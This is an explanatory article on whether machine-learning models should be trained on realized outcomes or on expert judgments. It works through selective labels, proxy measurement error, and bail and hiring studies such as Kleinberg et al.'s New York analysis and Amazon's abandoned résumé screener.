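# Training AI on past outcomes or on present expert judgment

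## What a training target is, and two places to get one

A training target, or label, is the value that a machine-learning model learns to predict for each example in its training data. In supervised learning, the most common way to build a predictive model, developers gather past cases, describe each by features such as a loan applicant's income, debts and employment history, and attach a label to each. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the labels, without checking whether the labels are worth predicting. The finished model makes predictions for new cases that don't have labels yet.

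Labels generally come from two places. A lender can wait to see which borrowers default, or it can have an experienced loan officer judge each application on the day it arrives. Both methods produce a column of ones and zeros, and the same software can fit a model to either column. A model that learns from defaults is outcome-trained, and one that learns from the officer's verdicts is judgment-trained.

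Developers face the same choice when training AI systems that act rather than predict. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for training these systems, replaces the label with a score, called a reward, and adjusts the model's behavior to raise it. A coding agent (a model that writes and runs software on its own) can receive a reward when its program passes tests, which is a result, or when a reviewer approves of the code, which is a judgment. Hindsight feedback falls between the two, because a person gives the rating but only after seeing the real or simulated consequences.

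### How the target fixes what a model learns

A short derivation in Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, makes the dependence exact. Sort all the cases into groups with identical features $x$. The model receives nothing that could tell the members of a group apart, so it has to give them all one prediction, $p$. Let the label $y$ be 1 or 0, and let $q_x$ be the share of the group with $y = 1$. If $S(p, y)$ is the score for predicting $p$ when the label is $y$, the group's average score is

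$$A_x = (1-q_x)\,S(p,0) + q_x\,S(p,1)$$

The score over everyone is the mean of these group scores, weighted by group size, so it depends on the labels only through the rate $q_x$ in each group. Under the Brier score, $S = (p-y)^2$, where lower is better, a group's score is $(1-q_x)p^2 + q_x(p-1)^2$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $p = q_x$, so the best possible prediction is the label's rate among cases with the same features. The same holds for every proper scoring rule, which is any score on which a forecaster does best by stating honest probabilities.

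Changing the label changes what a model learns from the same inputs. Suppose a lender gives loans to 100 applicants whose files look the same. Ten default, though the loan officers had marked 30 as likely to. A model trained on outcomes should give each applicant a risk of 0.10, and one trained on the officers' judgments should give 0.30. Each estimate exactly matches the rate in the labels that model was trained on. A larger network or ten times the data would make both models settle more firmly on those numbers, but would not bring them closer together. Slides from the National Academies illustrate the same effect with images, where an algorithm trained on the same knee X-rays learns one thing when the label is a clinical severity score and another when it is the patient's pain.

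### Outcomes, decisions and assessments

"What happened" can mean two different things in an institution's files. A realized outcome is what followed the moment of prediction, such as a default, a new arrest or a recovery. A recorded decision is a past human choice kept on file, such as to hire, refuse or detain someone. An expert assessment is separate from both. It is a qualified person's judgment of a case, made before the result or without knowledge of it.

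A firm's list of past applicants might include a column marked "hired". This column records managers' decisions, though in everyday speech it is fair to call them the outcomes of the applications. Each decision reflects the manager's opinion of the applicant, the number of vacancies, and the strength of whoever else applied that month. The entry was complete once the manager decided, so it contains nothing about how the person went on to work. A model that learns from this column predicts whom the managers would pick, which makes it judgment-trained even if the vendor describes it differently. The judgments are also rather poor ones to train on, since nobody asked the managers to judge carefully for the record.

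Some labels fall between outcomes and expert judgments. A supervisor's review written a year after hiring comes late enough to measure an outcome, but it is still an opinion. An arrest usually follows a crime, but it also depends on a police officer's decision to act.

Notation helps to keep these apart. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses $X$ for the features, $D$ for institutions' decisions about individuals, and $Y$ for the outcomes those decisions may affect. "Hired" is a value of $D$. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also uses $Y^*$ for the construct (what the decision-maker cares about) and $Z$ for information available to the human but not to the model.

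| Symbol | Meaning | For a lender | For an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | features the model receives | application form, credit history | résumé, test scores |
| $Z$ | what only the human knows | a telephone call | manner at the interview |
| $D$ | the human decision | lend or refuse | hire or reject |
| $Y$ | the recorded outcome | default | supervisor's later review |
| $Y^*$ | the construct | creditworthiness | job performance |

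Most constructs can't be observed directly, so developers use a proxy, a measurable $Y$ that stands in for the construct $Y^*$. Often the institution chose the proxy long before developers got involved. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals keep detailed cost records because they have to bill insurers. $Y(1)$ denotes what would happen to a person under one decision, and $Y(0)$ what would happen under the other. Each person gets only one decision, so records never contain the other value, which is called a counterfactual outcome.

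### How targets fail

A target can fail in four ways. First, it may be missing for some cases. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, and a court never learns what a detained defendant would have done on bail. Statisticians call this problem selective labels when outcomes exist only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Second, the decision may change the target, as when a tutor helps a struggling pupil and so changes the exam result that the model had to predict. This is called performative prediction if the prediction itself causes the change, as when a forecast of death leads doctors to withdraw life support. Third, the target may be a poor proxy that differs from the construct in some of the cases that matter. Fourth, it may be noisy, so that two raters, or one rater on two days, label the same case differently.

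These failures compound. In a second version of the example with a hundred identical files, the loan officers refuse the 30 applicants they had marked as doubtful. They had heard something useful on the telephone, so seven of the ten future defaulters are among those 30. The lender now has 70 borrowers and three defaults, and a model trained on these outcomes learns a risk of about 4 percent, when the true risk for people with such files is 10 percent. If the lender then dismisses the officers and relies on the model, it will lend to all hundred applicants, expecting four defaults, and get ten.

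Guerdan and colleagues name the parts of such a story and, more usefully, work out when each can occur. They draw a diagram of causes and effects among the five quantities in the table and ask whether an arrow runs from $D$ to $Y$. Where one does, five biases threaten the target:

- Selective labels leave gaps in it.
- Selection bias makes the gaps uneven, because earlier decisions favored some sorts of people over others.
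- Confounding arises when something the model lacks, like the telephone call, influenced both the decision and the outcome. Standard causal methods cannot then fully repair the damage.
- Intervention effects change the outcome itself. A model of plain past outcomes will understate the danger to those high-risk people who respond best to help, because many of them got help.
- Outcome measurement error is the systematic gap between $Y$ and $Y^*$.

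When no arrow runs from $D$ to $Y$, measurement error is the only remaining problem. Guerdan and colleagues put human annotation in this category, because a moderator who rates a comment as toxic doesn't change the comment. This is a strong general argument for using expert assessments as targets. A developer can pay experts to label every case, including the refused applicants, without affecting the cases. But the quality of the targets then depends on the experts' accuracy, and ratings vary with who gives them, how much context the raters have and how the instructions are worded. Recorded decisions share part of the advantage of expert labels, since every applicant has one, and this probably explains much of their appeal.

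The harm from measurement error depends on its pattern. Purely random error is fairly harmless because it cancels out over many cases. Error that hits positives and negatives at different rates biases the predictions. Error that depends on who the person is is worse. If police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, for example, the model learns the difference in policing as a difference in crime. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) uses examples from health care to show that models of mismeasured proxies can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that bias from this source is harder to detect than bias from others. Adding features doesn't necessarily help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that developers should leave a feature out if, with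 the other features held fixed, it correlates with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other.

Ordinary testing will miss all of this. Guerdan and colleagues split the building of a model into a measurement step, which picks an available quantity (the proxy) to represent $Y^*$, and a prediction step, which fits a model to that quantity. Developers can use cases held back from training to check the prediction step but not the measurement step, because no data set contains $Y^*$. One alternative is the Oracle Test, a thought experiment proposed by Chouldechova and colleagues in 2018, in which developers imagine a model that predicts the proxy perfectly and ask what worries remain. For example, an employer who could perfectly predict who gets hired would still not know who can do the job. Yet of 72 experiments on people making decisions with algorithmic help, 66 treated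 the proxy as the construct itself, gave the human and the model the same information, and ignored any effect of decisions on outcomes.

### Statistics against experts

The debate over experts and outcomes is older than machine learning. In 1954 the Minnesota psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared how well clinicians and formulas forecast human behavior from the same information. Recht describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess assembled 21 factors about men who came before the Illinois parole board, scored each factor 0 or 1 and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

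Burgess also compared the score with two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions that a man would keep to his parole were right 85 and 80 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the score. Their predictions of a violation were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for the score. The score beat the better psychiatrist by one percentage point in the first comparison and tied in the second, though the psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain" while the score classified everyone.

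Later reviews found the same pattern. In 2000, Grove and colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of formulas with experts. Formulas did better by about five percentage points or more in 46 percent of them, experts did substantially better in under 6 percent, and the rest were close. In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues pooled 48 comparisons and found that statistical methods did better in 52 percent and clinicians in 10 percent.

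This record does not show that outcomes are the better training target, because the studies had already chosen the outcome as the metric for both sides. The psychiatrists were predicting the target Burgess had picked, parole violation, rather than supplying their own. Recht argues that once both sides accept average success as the metric, the result follows almost by definition, since the derivation above makes the rate among similar cases the best prediction available. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the metric already fixes the best procedure. By the same argument, if predictions were scored on agreement with a panel of senior parole officers, a good formula built on the panel's past verdicts should beat one built on violations.

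They do show something narrower, which is that if $Y$ is what matters and exists for everyone, an expert's forecast of $Y$ is often a worse target than $Y$ itself, and a model trained on the forecasts will tend to learn their errors too. Parole does not fully meet the second condition, because a man whom the board keeps in prison cannot violate parole. Meehl limited the claim to questions with a short list of possible answers. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, which would include much of what people now ask a chatbot.

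### What experts know that the data omit

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of what a formula can miss. An actuarial table puts the chance that Professor Glotz will go to the movies on a Friday at 90 percent, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The clinician notices the leg, which the table doesn't account for. Meehl responded by counting how often clinicians are right when they claim to have noticed such an exception.

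Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, turn that reply into a method. They call a group of cases indistinguishable if no model in some chosen class can separate its members any further, meaning that for every model $f$ in the class, the covariance of $f(X)$ with $Y$ inside the group is at most a small number $\alpha$ in absolute value. If the expert's judgments still track the outcome inside the group, the expert is adding something that those models cannot extract from $X$. A simple regression of $Y$ on the expert's judgment, fitted group by group, then beats every model in the class on squared error by at least four times the squared covariance between judgment and outcome, less $2\alpha$.

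They tried this on 3,617 emergency-room patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. Doctors have a standard nine-item checklist for such patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score. Physicians hospitalized 86 percent of the patients. About 42 percent of all the patients had an adverse outcome: they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to be readmitted within 30 days. As predictions of these outcomes, the physicians' decisions were right 55 percent of the time, whereas admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79 percent of the time. But that rule would have missed 27 percent of the patients who had an adverse outcome, while the physicians missed about 1 percent. A cutoff above 1 gives 60 percent accuracy and misses 2 percent, so the checklist remains competitive even when it is nearly as cautious as the physicians.

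Yet the physicians knew something that the models missed. Alur and colleagues divided the patients into seven groups within which shallow decision trees could predict little more about outcomes, and the physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes within those groups. The average gain was small. Adding the physicians' judgment lowered the mean squared error on 724 new patients from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which is not a statistically significant difference. The physicians' judgment was most useful for particular groups. A policy that consulted physicians about only one of the seven groups automated 86 percent of decisions and reduced the share of safe patients it hospitalized from 77.0 to 53.6 percent. It caught 97.4 percent of the patients in danger, below the 99 percent recommended in clinical guidelines.

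In this design the physician's judgment was an extra input, and the outcome remained the target. If the researchers had instead trained a model to imitate admissions from the nine items alone, it would have lost much of what the physicians noticed at the bedside, because a model without $Z$ can learn only the average decision for each $X$. Private knowledge is therefore a good reason to keep consulting the expert about each new case, but a weaker reason to use the expert's judgment as the label.

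The study's outcome $Y$ is also partly a recorded decision, because an urgent procedure happens when a specialist orders it. Alur and colleagues note that the emergency physician who admits a patient is usually not the specialist who decides on the procedure, and that the researchers could see which discharged patients came back. Their framework does not extend to settings where predictions influence the outcome. It works here largely because there is evidence about both admitted and discharged patients, whereas when a judge decides whether to detain defendants, there is evidence only about those released.

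## Bail: learning from defendants whom judges released

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge holds a bail hearing to decide whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant outright, set a sum the defendant must post to be released, or order detention. In most places, the law requires judges to base this decision not on guilt but on whether they predict the defendant would miss a court date or commit a new crime. New York state law limits the prediction to missed court dates. Bail decisions are unusually well suited to comparing training on outcomes with training on judges' decisions, because the law specifies which outcomes matter and the records include a decision for every defendant. However, the records include outcomes only for defendants who were released.

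### What the records leave out

Let $D=1$ mean that the judge releases a defendant, and let $Y(1)$ be what the defendant would do if released, with 1 for an offense and 0 for none. The risk for people with file $x$ is a weighted average over the people released and the people detained:

$$P(Y(1)=1\mid x) = P(D=1\mid x)\,P(Y=1\mid x,D=1) + P(D=0\mid x)\,P(Y(1)=1\mid x,D=0)$$

Court records supply everything on the right except the last factor, the rate at which detained people would have offended. A model trained on released defendants settles on the rate among them, $P(Y=1\mid x,D=1)$, so its error is

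$$P(Y=1\mid x,D=1) - P(Y(1)=1\mid x) = P(D=0\mid x)\,\bigl[P(Y=1\mid x,D=1) - P(Y(1)=1\mid x,D=0)\bigr]$$

The error is zero if judges release everyone with that file, or if the people they detain are no riskier than the people they release. Otherwise it grows with the share detained and with the judges' skill at noticing what the file omits, which makes the records of more skilled judges more misleading as training data.

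In a hypothetical group of 100 defendants with identical files, 50 would offend at a rate of 10 percent if released and the other 50 at a rate of 50 percent. The judge can tell them apart in court, perhaps from who turned up to support them, and releases only the first 50. Five of them offend, so the recorded rate is 10 percent. The true rate for people with this file is 30 percent, because 5 of the first group and 25 of the second would offend. (The formula gives the same gap: 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.50) = −0.20.) A model trained on the recorded outcomes would predict a 10 percent risk for all 100, so a court that releases anyone whose risk is below 20 percent would release them all and see 30 offenses instead of the 10 it expected.

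The model would even look perfectly calibrated on cases held back from training, because those also come from released defendants, 10 percent of whom offend.

A model trained on the judge's decisions about all 100 people learns that this judge detains half of those with this file. It can't identify which half, but it ranks the file as more worrying than one for which the judge detains one person in twenty. The detention rate therefore reflects some of what the judge noticed. A model trained on outcomes misses this information because the judge detained the dangerous people, so the data doesn't show what they would have done if released.

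The problem can continue after a court or lender adopts a model, because the model's scores then determine whose outcomes it can learn from next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) includes a simple linear example in which the loss on accepted people keeps falling as the model's only parameter rises. Training therefore pushes the parameter to the largest value allowed, even if that value does not suit the whole population.

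### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) proposed a method called contraction for testing a bail model when outcomes are missing for the defendants whom judges detained. If the model would detain someone whom the judge released, the effect is easy to work out, because the records show what that person did while free. Nobody knows what would have happened if a detained defendant had been released, so contraction only removes people from the released group.

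The method needs several judges who differ in leniency and who get similar mixes of cases. It then runs as follows:

1. Find the most lenient judges. Suppose they release 90 of every 100 defendants.
2. Rank those 90 by the model's predicted risk.
3. Detain the riskiest on paper, one at a time, until 80 remain, which is the number a stricter judge releases.
4. Count the offenses among the 80. The records contain every one of these outcomes, so this step involves no guesswork.
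5. Compare the count with the offenses among the 80 people whom the stricter judge released out of 100.

Because the two sets of 100 defendants are alike on average, a lower count in step 4 means the model made better choices than the stricter judge about whom to detain.

Contraction can't evaluate any policy that releases more people than the most lenient judges do. The policies it can evaluate are also hybrids, in which lenient judges make the first detentions and the model makes the rest.

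### New York City, 2008 to 2013

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues applied the method to New York City in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 2018. They had records of all arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, of which 758,027 led to a pretrial release decision. They set aside about 203,000 of these cases for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6 percent of the defendants in this second group, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear in court.

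The model was trained to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. The study calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, and many retellings repeat the word, but the main results are about missed court dates. The model was a set of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each small tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs were the current charge, the defendant's age, and the criminal record, including any earlier failures to appear. They did not include race or ethnicity.

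The judges' decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the defendants whom the model rated riskiest. The model predicted a 62.6 percent chance of failing to appear for the top 1 percent. Judges released 48.5 percent of this group, and 56.3 percent of those released failed to appear. The judges may have underestimated the risk, or they may have understood it and required a very high risk before detaining anyone.

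Differences in leniency help to separate the two explanations. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day, so Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The most lenient fifth released 82.9 percent of defendants, and the strictest fifth released 22.3 percentage points fewer. If strict judges differed only in detaining people at a lower level of risk, the extra people they detained would be the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. But the second most lenient group detained an extra 6.6 percent of defendants, and only a third of these came from the riskiest 12 percent, though all of them could have. The rest came from across the risk range.

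The researchers also trained a second model, the "predicted judge", on the same kind of inputs. It was trained to predict the judges' recorded decisions to release or detain, with no information about what defendants did afterward. Starting with the defendants released by the most lenient group of judges, the researchers used each model separately to choose which of them to detain until the release rate matched that of each stricter group.

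| Judges, by leniency | Extra detention, in percentage points | Cut in missed court dates: the judges | Cut: predicted judge | Cut: outcome-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 | 9.9% | 13.4% | 20.1% |
| Third fifth | 9.6 | 13.7% | 18.8% | 26.9% |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 | 20.6% | 25.4% | 34.9% |
| Strictest fifth | 22.3 | 30.7% | 39.9% | 49.8% |

All of these figures are relative to the most lenient fifth of judges, and within each row the judges and both models detain the same number of people. The outcome-trained model did best in every row, and the judges did worst. The model trained to imitate the judges closed between a third and a half of the gap between the other two.

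Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the skill of the lenient judges, who made the first detentions in every simulation, explained the simulation results. They trained a model only on defendants whom those judges released. If the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger in the courtroom, these defendants would be safer than their files suggest, and the model would predict too little risk for the people whom stricter judges released. Its predictions closely matched those people's actual outcomes.

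The study's best-known figures come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants by predicted risk and the court detains the riskiest first. This would have cut missed court dates by 24.7 percent at the judges' release rate, or detention by 41.9 percent with no change in missed court dates. The model also outperformed each of the 25 busiest judges. On a national file of 151,461 felony defendants, with new arrests added to the target, the corresponding reductions were 18.8 percent in missed court dates and new arrests, and 24.5 percent in detention.

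But full re-ranking releases some people whom judges detained, and their outcomes are missing. The researchers estimated those outcomes from released defendants with similar files, the same step that fails in the example of the 100 defendants. They gave two reasons to think that the resulting error is limited. First, most of the gain comes from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and the records include those people's outcomes. Second, the model still did better than the judges when the researchers recalculated the results under more pessimistic assumptions about the detained. The most pessimistic was that every extra person released beyond the most lenient judges' rate would have failed to appear. The researchers reported a remaining reduction in failures to appear of 14.4 percent, although the rates printed beside that figure (10.5 percent of all defendants, against 11.3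 percent under the judges) imply a reduction of only about 7 percent. Either figure leaves the model ahead, even under this unrealistic assumption.

### How a copy can beat the original

A model that learned only from judges could outperform them, even though the judges had all the information the model had and could also see the defendant. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had described this effect in a 1971 study of graduate admissions and called it judgmental bootstrapping.

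A little algebra shows when to expect it. Write a defendant's true risk as $r(x)+s$, where $r(x)$ is the average for the file and $s$ is the part that only someone in the courtroom could learn. Suppose the judge perceives

$$h = r(x) + s + b(x) + e$$

Here $b(x)$ is a consistent mistake about the file, such as giving too little weight to past failures to appear, and $e$ is noise from the judge's mood or the defendant's clothes. For any given file, $s$ and $e$ average zero and are unrelated to each other. A model trained on many such perceptions learns their average for each file, $r(x)+b(x)$, which leaves out both the noise and the private knowledge.

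| Predictor | What it predicts | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | $r(x)+s+b(x)+e$ | $b^2+\sigma_e^2$ |
| Model of the judge | $r(x)+b(x)$ | $b^2+\sigma_s^2$ |
| Outcome-trained model, with no outcomes missing | $r(x)$ | $\sigma_s^2$ |

In the table, $b^2$ is the average squared size of the consistent mistake, and $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_s^2$ are the variances of the noise and of the private knowledge. The copy is more accurate than the judge whenever the judge's noise has a larger variance than the judge's private knowledge. It still inherits every consistent mistake, so a model trained on complete outcomes is more accurate than the copy. The same logic applies to real judges, who give a yes or a no rather than a number, and the ranking matches the one in New York. In the example of the 100 identical defendants, by contrast, the judge has no consistent mistakes and no noise,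 so no model that uses only the file could do as well.

The predicted judge might also do better because it averages the habits of many judges, and a group's average judgment is often better than its members' individual judgments. To check, Kleinberg and colleagues trained separate models on the decisions of single judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also did better than the real judges, so the noise seems to lie within each judge. Judges treated low-risk defendants consistently, but among the riskiest fifth, where noise mattered most, some defendants were almost certain to be detained while others who were equally risky were released.

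A few judges make better release decisions than an algorithm, even though judges do worse on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges see an algorithm's risk score and recommendation and may override it. They compared the misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) under each judge with what would have followed if the algorithm alone had released the same share of defendants. They estimated the missing outcomes for detained defendants by comparing judges of different leniency. Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent would have done at least as well by tossing a coin.

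The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to predict release decisions from the recorded information, and compared the judges with it. The skilled judges did clearly better than the model of their own decisions, and the unskilled judges did clearly worse than theirs. This means that private knowledge outweighed noise only for the skilled judges. The two groups used the recorded information in much the same way and overrode the algorithm about equally often. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and money, while the unskilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. Unskilled judges also detained more low-risk people just after another defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

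This complicates the case for imitation. A model trained to copy a judge removes noise from the decisions and loses little if the judge is average, but it doesn't keep the skill of a skilled judge. A court can tell which of its judges are skilled only by checking their decisions against outcomes.

### Do judges want something else?

All of these comparisons score judges on missed court dates or new arrests. A judge who knowingly accepts a higher risk of a missed date to keep a parent at home, or to keep a violent man in jail, has not made a prediction error. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. They treat it as a serious threat to their results and address it by considering judges' other possible aims one at a time.

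The model would have done better than the judges even if they cared more about violence than about court dates, despite New York law. Detaining defendants by predicted failure to appear, at the same release rate, would also have cut arrests for violent crime by 15 percent and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13 percent. A model trained on those three crimes would have cut them by 57 percent and still done slightly better than the judges on court dates. Judges might also be trying to limit racial disparity, and the basic model would have raised the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population slightly, from 88.9 to 90.1 percent. But when the detained group had to match the judges' racial mix, the cut in missed court dates barely changed, at 24.6 percent, and it was still 23 percent when release rates had to be equal for all races. The gains also remained when the model had to match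 the judges' release rate in each three-month period, so crowded jails don't explain them.

The data don't include defendants' employment or family circumstances, so Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia in which eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions. Those judges' decisions moved toward the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already balancing all their aims well would have ignored the advice.

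That inference is shaky, because people follow advice for many reasons. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing reelection became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their compliance returned to normal soon afterward, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. This looks more like judges protecting themselves from blame than correcting their forecasts. It also suggests that some judges do have aims outside the statute, though not admirable ones.

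Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, tested the objection more generally. They asked whether any aims of a certain kind could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions, which avoided having to guess the judge's actual aims. Suppose a judge detains defendants whose risk is above some bar, which may differ by race and age. Among defendants of the same race and age, everyone released should fall below the bar and everyone detained above it, however much the judge learned in the courtroom. So released people in the highest band of predicted risk should not fail to appear more often than detained people in the lowest band would have. Nobody can observe how often those detained people would have failed to appear, but the records of more lenient judges put an upper limit on it. If the released people fail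 to appear more often than that limit, no such bar and no private information can explain the judge's decisions.

At least 20 percent of the 25 busiest judges failed this test. The result held whether the bar was the same for all defendants or could vary by race, by race and age, or by race and whether the charge was a felony. The judges' common error was responding too little to real differences in risk. This claim is much narrower than the finding that a model beats all 25 judges, but it is much harder to explain away. The test can't show whether the other judges erred or had different aims. It also can't rule out aims that depend on unrecorded facts such as marriage, if those facts also affect risk. New York rewrote its bail rules in 2019, so the result may not describe its courts today.

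The objection is much stronger outside bail. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because the law keeps the judge's aims narrow. They warn against applying the same reasoning to sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse all count but nobody measures them. A judge's sentences aren't necessarily wrong just because a model predicts reoffending better than the judge does.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

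Lenient judges' records can help correct a model as well as test it. Suppose other judges, just as perceptive as the original judge but more lenient, see groups similar to the 100 identical defendants and release the 50 safer people first. A judge who releases 80 people will see 20 offenses, a rate of 25 percent, and one who releases 90 will see 25, a rate of 27.8 percent. Extending a straight line through those two points gives an estimate of 30.6 percent at full release, which is much closer to the true 30 percent than the 10 percent estimated from the original judge's records alone.

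In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) applied this idea to New York City cases. They extrapolated from the most lenient real judges to estimate what the records of a judge who released nearly everyone would contain. Fitting a linear model requires only a few averages and correlations from the full population, so they could correct those quantities without guessing any individual's outcome.

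Arnold and colleagues used the same quantities to remove a racial disparity. A conventional model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points higher than white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, partly because Black defendants were more likely to have a prior felony conviction. They estimated how much each input differed by race among people with equal potential, subtracted that difference, and refitted the model, which eliminated the disparity. Mean squared error also fell by 12.1 percent, which they credit to the correction for missing outcomes.

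A gain of that size is slightly at odds with the earlier finding that missing outcomes did limited damage in New York, but the two studies measured different things. Kleinberg and colleagues needed the model to rank defendants roughly correctly, which a model can do even when its percentages are wrong. Squared error penalizes wrong percentages even when the ranking is right. Arnold and colleagues also counted new arrests as misconduct and used a simpler model. A court that releases people below a fixed level of risk needs accurate percentages, so it has more reason to make the correction.

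Extrapolation assumes that the line continues the same way up to full release. Without that assumption, the data give only a range for the offense rate under full release. In the original example, 5 of the 50 released defendants offended, and between zero and 50 of the detained defendants might have, so the rate could be from 5 to 55 percent. If a judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 25 offend, the range narrows to between 25 and 35 percent. The width of the range always equals the share detained. If courts assign cases at random, the lenient judge's narrower range also applies to the stricter judges' defendants. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) formalizes this use of random assignment as an instrumental variable, which affects the decision but is unrelated to the defendant's hidden traits, and examines when this is enough to determine a classifier's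 true error rate.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, asked what a court can learn about its algorithms if it knows nothing about how its judges chose whom to release. They studied the frontier, the set of algorithms that can't be made more accurate for one group without becoming less accurate for another or less fair. The data generally aren't enough to locate the frontier exactly. But for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, they are sometimes enough to prove that an algorithm already in use is not on it, whatever the detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers can then construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those missing outcomes are. So a court may be able to show that it should replace an algorithm even if it doesn't know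 how accurate either algorithm is.

They can locate the frontier exactly if two conditions hold. The first is that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that among people with the same file, those released are on average as risky as those detained. The second is that every kind of defendant has some chance of release. In the example, assuming the first condition gives an answer of 10 percent, which is wrong by 20 points. The condition implies that judges learn nothing useful in court, which is false for the skilled tenth of judges in the mid-Atlantic city.

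The condition that every kind of defendant has some chance of release can also fail. If all judges detain everyone charged with a certain crime, even the most lenient judge's cases include no outcomes for those defendants. A court would have to release a few of them to observe what happens, or follow De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018) and use the judges' agreement in place of the missing label.

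## Hiring: learning from whom the firm took on

In 2014 Amazon began building software to read résumés and give each job applicant one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, draws on the accounts of five people familiar with the project. A team of about a dozen in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job and location. The team trained them on résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men, and taught them to recognize some 50,000 terms. By 2015 the company had realized that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills and more to verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common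 on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon edited the models to ignore those terms, but it couldn't be sure that they wouldn't sort people unfairly in other ways. It disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources also said that the tool often recommended unqualified people and that its results were almost random, though people usually retell this as a story about gender bias. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it didn't dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

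Dastin does not say what label the models learned. They may have treated every past applicant as a good example, or only those Amazon hired, but neither label would have identified who did the job well.

Some vendors have since used a similar target on a much larger scale. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model estimates how closely an applicant's results resemble those of the employees. That resemblance is some evidence of performance if the client picks its best employees as examples, but the random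 people may include many who would do the job just as well.

US guidelines flag a job for scrutiny when one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. By that standard, the models disadvantaged Black applicants in 10.6 percent of the positions with enough data to test, although pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from every model. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the people the models recommended did better work.

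### The interviewers' verdict as a target

Employers must choose for themselves what to predict, whereas New York's bail law specifies this for judges. Employers also rarely have any record of how the applicants they rejected would have worked out. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020), revised until 2024 and then published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, uses a prediction target partway between a recruiter's opinion and success at work.

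The data came from a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95 percent after only reading the applications. The remaining applicants had a first interview, often about a hypothetical business problem, and those who did well had more interviews with people they would probably work under. The hiring team then graded each candidate on technical skills, communication and cultural fit, and voted. About one in ten of the people interviewed took a job at the company.

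The target was whether an applicant, if interviewed, would get an offer and accept it. For a recruiter deciding whom to interview, this is a realized outcome, because it comes later and other people determine it. For the employer, it is mostly a recorded decision. If the interviewers overrate confident talkers, a model trained on their votes will learn to favor the résumés of confident talkers. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and present their results as a test of whether software can improve the firm's choices by the firm's own standards.

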